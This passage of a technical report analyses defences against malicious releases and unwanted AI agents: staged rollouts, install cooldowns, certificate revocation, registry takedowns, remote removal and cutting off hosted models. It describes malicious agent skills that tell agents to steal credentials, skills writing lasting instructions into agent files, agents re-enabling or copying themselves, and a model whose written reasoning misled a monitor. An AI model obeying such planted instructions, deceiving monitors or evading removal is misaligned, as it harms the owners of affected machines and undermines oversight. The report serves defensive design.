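Companies that make AI agents could repeat the mistake by releasing an app in stages but then changing its hosted model, or the instructions it runs on, for every user at once. Changes to the model and its instructions also need to be released in stages.

### How many machines a stage needs

Suppose each machine independently has a probability q per day of producing a confirmed report, meaning one that leads the vendor to recognise the fault. The chance that n machines produce at least one such report in t days is:

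chance of a report = 1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

Here 1 − q is the chance that one machine produces no report on one day, and n × t is the number of machine-days. Running 10,000 machines for three days gives 30,000 machine-days. If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one report is about 95%. If q is 1 in a million, it is about 3%. As a rule of thumb, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ q machine-days, so when q is 1 in a million, it would take a million machines running for three days.

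Apple offers developers a seven-day schedule for automatic App Store updates. The table applies the formula to an app on a million phones.

| Day | Phones with the update | Chance of a report so far, q = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a report so far, q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 95% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 32% |
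| 6 | 50% | Over 99.9% | 59% |
| 7 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 85% |

The developer would probably catch the conspicuous fault while only 2% of phones had the update. The chance of catching the quiet fault doesn't exceed 50% until day six, when half of all users already have the update. Staged rollouts are far better at catching conspicuous faults than quiet ones, and running the stages a few days longer makes little difference to this.

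A real attack gives a rough idea of q. In early 2026, attackers put password-stealing code into LiteLLM, a Python component that connects programs to AI models. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx records more than 119,000 downloads of the infected versions and 13 user reports, or about one report for every 9,200 downloads. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people discovered the attack because a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the reporting rate might have been far lower.

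The LiteLLM figures also show how the independence assumption fails. If each download had carried the same independent chance of an immediate report, the expected wait for the first report would have been about 12 minutes. The first report came after 79 minutes and, assuming a steady rate, roughly 62,000 downloads. People need time to work out what has gone wrong, and once one person says so in public, others quickly report it too.

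Machines with the same owner aren't independent either. If 10,000 machines belong to 50 companies, and each company's security team either investigates or doesn't, the vendor has 50 observers rather than 10,000. Malicious code can also stay inactive until the rollout is over, which makes q zero throughout the rollout. Copies of an AI agent that run the same model with the same instructions will often make the same choice, so a thousand well-behaved copies in the first stage are weaker evidence than a thousand independent trials would be.

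### Waiting periods

Most people who publish on an open registry can't run a staged rollout. npm gives a new version to anyone who requests it, and a small component usually sends no health reports back to its maintainer. Users have therefore started to delay installing new releases themselves. Their installer checks the publication date in the registry and ignores any version published too recently. If version 4.2 of a component is ten days old and version 4.3 is ten minutes old, the photo editor's build gets 4.2.

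Few companies used to wait before installing new releases. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied used at least one component within a day of its release. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest.

In *Package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) surveys the tools that now offer a delay and finds at least 14 names for the setting. JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a notice to users of its package-storage service, lists the current defaults for npm, pnpm and Yarn, which install JavaScript packages.

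| Tool | Default waiting period |
|---|---|
| npm | None, though users have been able to set one since February 2026 |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day |
| Yarn, recent versions | One day |
| Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates | Three days, except for security updates |
| Snyk's automatic upgrades | 21 days, which users can't change |
| Extension updates in the code editor VS Code | Two hours, except for Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI |

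The exception in VS Code is understandable, but it removes the delay for some of the most widely used coding agents. If someone stole publishing credentials from a company that makes one of these agents, their malicious updates would skip the delay too.

Defaults matter because few people change them. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had set a delay, usually of seven days, and at least 43 of those had done so in response to a warning from a security-checking tool. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for all Dependabot users (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026), which probably protected more projects in a day than a year of advice had.

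### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI in which the attackers used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because all 40 were removed within two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

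pnpm's default waiting period is loose. If no release that is old enough fits the request, pnpm installs a newer one. The waiting period is strict when users set it themselves.

Other reviews also show that short delays help a lot. The security engineer William Woodruff found that eight of ten prominent attacks lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. A one-day wait would have kept OpenClaw off the machines that received it through Cline, since Cline published a clean version after eight hours.

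But these reviews cover only attacks that somebody discovered, and most of those were easy to notice. A week's wait would not have helped against the CCleaner, SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks, where the malicious code went unnoticed for at least four weeks. Datadog also expects patient attackers to adapt by delaying when their code runs until the wait is over. A wait does not help if an agent's instructions change on a server, because there is no new release to hold back.

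### Who examines a release first

If everybody waits three days, an attack that would have been discovered on the first day might be discovered on the fourth instead. The programmer Cal Paterson (2026) makes a moral version of this objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, arguing that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers.

Woodruff replied that security companies examine new releases whether or not anybody installs them, and have a commercial reason to do it quickly (Brockmeier (2026), *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). The evidence mostly supports him. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes. The scanner described in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) averages 34 seconds per package. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested another scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. Each day, that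 scanner found two or three malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. At 34 seconds per package, a single machine could just about scan 2,500 a day, so three days is plenty of time for a scan and a human check.

Scanners don't catch everything, though. Users' reports and a lucky crash played a large part in exposing the LiteLLM compromise, and the scanner that ran Claude's malicious package leaked its own company's credentials.

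Paterson also overlooks that people who wait protect those who don't, much as vaccinated people protect others. In the earlier example of an npm worm, 1,000 installations gave the worm four new publishers. If 80% of those machines had waited, only 200 would have installed the infected packages, and the worm would have gained 0.8 new publishers on average and died out.

Paterson would rather have the registry hold every release for a few days before giving it to anyone. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar, holding packages for a minimum of 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition. A delay at the registry would protect people who never set one up themselves, and the registry could use the time to tell maintainers about the coming release. A message saying "version 2.3.0 will go public on Friday" would have alerted Cline's staff before anybody installed OpenClaw.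 Woodruff agrees that this design is better but thinks it would be hard to take instant publishing away from people who are used to it. Registries could start with their most popular packages, where a bad release does the most damage.

### Urgent fixes and the Cyber Resilience Act

Waiting is a bad idea when the installed version has a known security hole. Once a fix is public, attackers can compare it with the old code to find out what it repairs, and a commenter on Brockmeier's article says language models have made this much faster. Another commenter replies that attackers can't reach everyone at once. If they reach 1% of vulnerable websites a day, a three-day delay exposes about 3% of them and a week about 7%. That risk may be acceptable for a small site, but not if a worm can exploit the hole, because a worm may arrive within minutes.

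The law favors fast security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from 11 December 2027, will require manufacturers of software and connected devices to fix security holes without delay and distribute the fixes promptly. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, but users must be able to opt out or postpone them. The Act's preamble exempts two kinds of product from the automatic-update rule. These are components meant for use inside other products, and products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates, such as industrial systems that an update could interrupt.

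The Act calls for automatic installation within "an appropriate timeframe", which probably leaves room for a rollout over several hours or a few days. The photo editor's company would find it harder to defend a fixed one-week wait for a component with a known vulnerability. The Act will also lead more machines to install new code without anyone's approval, but this is still a good tradeoff because a self-spreading agent could also exploit unpatched machines.

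The usual compromise is to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot proposes them immediately and overrides the delays set in pnpm and Yarn. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the installed version has a published security warning. npm now warns users when their waiting period blocks a security fix. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* argues that a flat delay guards against the wrong danger, because known security holes are much more common than malicious releases. This criticism is fair for delays without exemptions but applies less to Dependabot's.

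Exemptions from a waiting period create their own gaps. codenote.pages.dev's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a team whose 24-hour wait blocked an urgent patch. The team sensibly exempted the affected packages instead of switching off the wait for everything. But exempting one exact version is safer, because according to pnpm, an exemption by package name covers every version, so a team that forgets to remove it will also accept a malicious release next year.

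It also matters who decides that a release is a security fix. If the publisher's own label were enough, anyone with a stolen credential could use it to skip the wait. Hex avoids this by checking for a warning about the old version rather than relying on a claim about the new one. The Cyber Resilience Act may also help, because it requires manufacturers to release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. A company could then install a small fix immediately and delay the larger feature release, which has more room to hide an agent.

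### What would reveal an unwanted agent

OpenClaw doesn't crash the machines it runs on. A vendor that monitored only crashes and complaints would have seen nothing wrong with a release that installed it, however slow the rollout. The vendor would need to monitor signals related to what agents do.

For ordinary software such as the photo editor, useful signals would include contacting an AI provider for the first time, starting a background process that survives a restart, and reading files that contain passwords. An agent with its own model would also use several extra gigabytes of memory. Suppose an automatic check for such changes has a 1 in 100 chance per day of exposing the agent on any given machine. By the rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection would then take about 300 machine-days instead of three million. Choosing a better signal therefore helps far more than adding days to the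 rollout.

These signals work less well if the product is itself an agent. A coding agent routinely contacts a model, runs commands and installs packages, so its vendor would have to look for changes in how often it takes certain actions. If the old version used a publishing credential in 1 session out of 10,000 and the new one does so in 1 out of 500, the rollout should stop until somebody knows why. The vendor should count actions rather than rely on the agent's explanations, since Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

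Such monitoring reduces privacy, since a list of the programs and websites a machine uses reveals a lot about its owner. Vendors can limit the loss by collecting only totals, such as the number of machines on which the editor contacted an AI provider.

A vendor could also compare the number of copies that check for updates with the number it installed. If it installed an agent on 10,000 machines and 10,400 copies check in, something is making extra copies. This works only for copies that still contact the vendor. A copy that runs elsewhere with its updater removed sends no health signals, so the rollout would still look healthy.

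## Revocation, takedown and remote removal

If a bad release gets past a staged rollout or a waiting period, somebody has to withdraw it from machines that already have it. They can revoke the publisher's certificate, remove the release from the registry, delete or disable it remotely, cut the agent off from its hosted model, or try to recall the model's weights. Measures that stop new installations may not affect a copy that is already running, and hardly any of these measures work on a machine that is offline.

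### Revoking a certificate

The certificate authority that issued a certificate can also revoke it, usually after a complaint from an antivirus company, a researcher or the certificate's owner. The authority publishes the revocation but doesn't contact users' machines, which are supposed to look it up when they check a signed file.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured how well revocation worked on Windows. They gathered 145,582 code-signing certificates and checked the certificate authorities' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017. For 254 revoked certificates that they could match to files on VirusTotal, they measured the delay between antivirus engines first detecting signed malware and the certificate's revocation. The average delay was 171.4 days and the longest was 1,553 days. The median was only 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases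 raised the average. Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate unless its owner had a good reason for delay.

These figures exclude certificates that were never revoked. According to the slides for *The Broken Shield*, such certificates made up two-thirds of the compromised certificates in the researchers' earlier work.

Nobody can revoke a certificate without knowing that criminals are using it. To estimate how many such certificates there were, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

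estimated total = certificates on list A × certificates on list B ÷ certificates on both lists

The number of unrevoked certificates in use by malware can be estimated from the overlap between two lists of them. If one list has 100 certificates, another has 60, and 20 appear on both, the estimate is 300, although the lists name only 140 between them. Applied to data from the security company Symantec and from VirusTotal, this method gave an estimate of between 1,004 and 1,786 certificates, depending on the week. That was 2.7 times as many as the two sources had seen. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

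The authority must also choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose a thief steals the photo editor company's key in June and signs malware with it, and the authority revokes the certificate as of July. Signed files often carry a trusted timestamp, and Windows still accepts any file timestamped before the revocation date, including the thief's. Dating the revocation back to the day of issue would invalidate the malware, but also every legitimate release signed with that certificate. Authorities chose a date later than the day of issue in 83% of the 5,410 revocations in the study. The paper gives two counts of malware files that stayed valid because of a badly chosen date, 250 in its main text and 402 in its summary. The lower count is about 5% of the malware examined.

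Even when a certificate was correctly revoked, users could still run files signed with it. Windows treated those files as unsigned and warned that the publisher was unknown. If Windows couldn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, it normally trusted the file. This is understandable, since people need to open ordinary programs when they're offline. But 13 of the revocation lists were unavailable throughout the study, and 788 certificates gave no address for checking whether they had been revoked.

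Those measurements are now nine years old. For Mac software, Apple issues and revokes developers' certificates, which should make revocation faster. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a study of Mac malware, nevertheless found several samples that multiple antivirus products had detected before Apple revoked the certificates. It concludes that Apple could have revoked them sooner by using those detections. The examples show that delays persist, but not how long they typically last.

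Revoking a certificate would be a poor way to stop an unwanted agent. It doesn't normally end a program that is already running, and the text files that define a personality self-replicator have no certificate to revoke.

### Removing a release from a registry

A registry's staff can remove a release, and the release's maintainer can do so within the registry's rules. The registry then stops distributing the file, but copies already installed on machines stay there. The file may also still be available from mirrors or from a company's own store of downloaded packages.

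According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, the bad Cline release installed OpenClaw globally, for the whole machine rather than as part of Cline, so updating or deleting Cline left OpenClaw in place. Removing OpenClaw from npm would not have deleted the installed copies either.

Skills are harder to take down because they are folders of ordinary files that people copy freely. In July 2026, attackers copied existing skills on skills.sh, a hub run by the web company Vercel. They waited until people had installed the copies and then added instructions that made agents steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one group of related skills had 1.7 million installations, including repeat installations by the same people. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills researchers had identified, but anyone who had installed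 one still had to delete it by hand.

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the companies removed the listings within twelve hours of the researchers' report. But copies remained in other code repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listings and on users' machines. The attackers had also put the same installation file in seven places, so removing one copy left the other six. The skill format has no way to signal to an installed copy that its publisher or hub has withdrawn it.

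Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a package name that a language model had invented. By January 2026, the name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories through copied and translated skill files. Eriksen registered it on npm before an attacker could, and agents began downloading his empty package. This single registration protected the agents without the need to contact the owners of all 237 repositories to correct the skills.

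Deleting a skill may not undo what it did. Li and colleagues warn that a skill can write to the instruction files that an agent reads at the start of every session. The agent can't tell those additions from its owner's notes, and it will keep following them after the skill is deleted.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that at least eight skills its researchers had manually confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub when it was published.

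### Deleting or disabling installed software

Remote removal works on copies that people have already installed. The store or vendor sends the order through software on the device that regularly contacts its servers.

Google first used remote removal on Android in June 2010, against two apps that a security researcher had built as an experiment. The apps misrepresented their purpose but did no damage, and most users had already deleted them. Google (2010) cited its store's terms of service and removed the remaining copies. The researcher wrote in *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) that Google could also install apps remotely, which he expected to upset people more.

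The first serious case came in March 2011. Symantec estimated that 50,000 to 200,000 people had downloaded at least one of 52 malicious apps in four days, according to Dark Reading's *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*. The apps exploited flaws in older versions of Android to gain full control of the phone. In *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011), Google announced that it was deleting the apps remotely and sending affected phones an update to undo the exploits, without users having to do anything.

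The extra update was necessary because a program with full control of a phone can install hidden components that remain after the original app is deleted. For this reason, a security researcher quoted by Dark Reading advised people to factory-reset their phones. If an agent had created accounts or started copies of itself elsewhere, those would also remain after it was deleted, and a factory reset would not remove them.

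Google's *On-device protections* explains that Play Protect now deletes the most harmful apps and only disables less harmful ones. A disabled app keeps its data, and the user can turn it back on. Play Protect scans each phone daily and runs a full scan when an offline phone reconnects. Users can also switch Play Protect off. Engadget's *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know* explains how, and notes that automatic removal is unpopular with people who want to install whatever they like.

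Chrome can do much the same with extensions, as when Google disabled The Great Suspender in 2021. That was the right decision, but the extension had been holding people's idle tabs, and many users had to work out how to recover them.

### The police update to Emotet

Police have also removed malware through its operators' own update channel. The malware, Emotet, spread mainly through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. Installed copies regularly fetched updates from the operators' servers.

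In January 2021, police in several countries took control of the Emotet botnet's servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign officers working with the FBI replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the police file at their next scheduled update, and it cut them off from the criminals. Investigators had found about 1.6 million internet addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020.

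On 25 April 2021, code planted by Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, uninstalled Emotet. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) puts the number of remaining infected systems at roughly a million. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA spoke of more than 50,000 systems redirected to police servers. These figures probably count different things, and neither shows exactly how many computers the police cleaned.

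The uninstaller stopped Emotet and prevented it from starting again, but left behind any other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet. The security firm Malwarebytes found that the uninstaller failed at one of its few steps, moving a file. This did no harm, but a worse fault could have damaged a very large number of computers whose owners didn't know the police were running code on them.

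The operation left legal questions unresolved. In *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, BornCity asked whether changing software on other people's computers counted as computer sabotage, a crime in Germany. Some German critics welcomed the result but thought the BKA had probably exceeded its powers. Infected computers were in many countries, and WaterISAC noted that it was unclear whether the April removal covered those in the United States. The US Justice Department stressed that the January action affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' own files.

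A 2026 German bill, published by the Bundestag, proposes a clearer legal basis for the BKA and the Federal Police to block or redirect internet traffic and to read, delete and change dangerous data on computer systems. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies overlapping powers without binding rules on how they should agree. The concern is practical as well as constitutional, because two agencies working on the same malware could ruin each other's operation.

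Like the seizure of the SolarWinds attackers' domain, this approach would work only against an agent that relied on a server the police could take over.

### Cutting off the model and its keys

A provider of hosted models can stop an agent without access to the machine it runs on. The provider cancels the account key, and the agent's next request fails. The key's owner can usually cancel it too, from the provider's website. The harness stays on the machine and may keep running, but it has no model to choose its next action. Offline copies aren't a concern, because an agent that uses a hosted model doesn't work offline.

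This is the fastest of the five measures and the easiest to reverse if the provider has made a mistake. But as described earlier, the agent may switch to another key or model, and copies that use many owners' accounts are hard to single out.

An agent's publishing credentials need cancelling too, but sometimes not straight away. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that some 2026 malware would have erased a developer's files if the company had revoked a stolen credential. For victims of the keyv worm, Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, recommends this order:

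1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on.
2. Save the evidence.
3. Remove the malware.
4. Revoke and replace the credentials, starting with those for npm.

He adds that companies should rebuild any machine on which the worm definitely ran, since a list of known malicious files may be incomplete.

After the TanStack attack in May, by contrast, the security firm Socket told victims to replace all their credentials immediately, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Both approaches carry a risk, because the thief can keep using a stolen credential while the victim cleans up. Disconnecting the machine takes a minute, so it makes sense to do that first in either case. The victim should then finish the clean-up within hours.

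### Why nobody can recall open weights

A publisher can delete its own copy of an open model, and a hub can take down the model's page, but neither can delete copies that people have already downloaded. A weights file in a format such as safetensors contains no code that could check whether the publisher has withdrawn the model. A developer could build such a check into the software that loads the model, but users could avoid it by loading the model with different software.

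In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People had already downloaded it, and they uploaded copies to Hugging Face under other names. The licence allowed this, but a stricter licence would have helped only against people Microsoft could identify and sue.

A takedown works only if every copy is deleted. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, ten copies are left, and anyone who kept one can share it with everyone else. Hubs could search for files with the same hash, but this wouldn't find modified copies.

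Shutting down the machines that run a model is more realistic than recalling its file, at least for large models. A model with 122 billion parameters needs a server with expensive chips, and if somebody rents that server, the hosting company can shut it down. This doesn't work for a model that fits on a laptop, because its user doesn't need to rent a server.

### The case for stronger removal powers

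Owners often don't know what is on their machines, so a store that can disable a bad program protects people who would never read a security warning. A disable order that reached most machines within minutes could also stop the growth of a worm like the one in the earlier npm example, where each infected publisher led to four more. Package registries can't disable installed packages today. Giving that power to them, or to the programs that install packages, would close the largest gap in the response to the Cline release.

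The main objection to a removal system is that it is another update channel that somebody could capture. In 2012, an intruder tricked Apple's support staff into giving him access to the journalist Mat Honan's account, then used Apple's remote-wipe feature to erase Honan's phone, tablet and laptop. Someone who captured a registry's removal system could erase software on millions of machines, perhaps starting with their security software. If the system could also install programs, as Android's could in 2010, an attacker could use it to spread an agent. Kim and colleagues found a smaller version of this danger in a certificate authority's revocation service, whose web domain had lapsed and was for sale. They warned that a buyer might revoke all of the authority's certificates or none of them. Concealing revocations is more likely, because authorities sign their revocation lists and a buyer couldn't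 easily forge one.

Legitimate owners can misuse the power too. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to the book, and later apologised. A commenter on Google's 2011 announcement predicted that governments would demand the removal of apps that helped their opponents. Something similar happened with ICEBlock in 2025, although Apple only removed the app from its store, and people who already had it could keep using it. If Apple had routinely removed apps from devices too, they might have lost it.

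These risks are a stronger reason to limit remote removal than to rule it out. A registry could be allowed to disable one exact release, but not to install anything or touch other files. Each order could require signatures from two organisations, much as The Update Framework requires several keys, and a public log could record it. Disabling is also better than deleting, because people would then lose a few hours to a false alarm rather than their data.

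Owners should be able to overrule an order, but an agent with its owner's permissions could turn itself back on, which wasn't a concern with ordinary apps. The override would therefore need something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a physical key. Instead of disabling a legitimate program like OpenClaw, the installer could show a notice that the program came with a release that has since been withdrawn, and let the owner choose whether to keep it.

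Such a system would have dealt with most of the copies from the Cline release. It would do little about someone who keeps an agent running on purpose, since that person can disconnect the machine or use an installer that ignores removal orders. It would therefore help mainly with accidents and with attacks on people who don't know they are hosting an agent. Those are probably the most common cases, and handling them doesn't require a removal power that owners can't refuse.

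### The five measures compared

The table assumes that somebody has already identified the bad release or agent.

| Measure | Who can order it | How it reaches the machine | New installations | Running copies | Offline copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking a certificate | The certificate authority, or Apple for Mac software | The machine looks up the certificate | Often only a warning on Windows | Usually continue | Continue |
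| Removing a release from a registry | The registry, or the maintainer within its rules | It doesn't | Stop at that registry, but not at mirrors | Continue | Continue |
| Remote removal | The store or vendor, or police who control the malware's servers | Through software that contacts those servers | Stop where that software is active | Stop, but copies elsewhere continue | Continue until they reconnect |
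| Cutting off a hosted model | The model's provider or the key's owner | The agent's next request fails | Can't use that account | Stop, unless they have another key or model | Can't work offline anyway |
| Recalling open weights | Nobody, though publishers and hubs can stop offering them | It doesn't | Stop only at that source | Continue | Continue |
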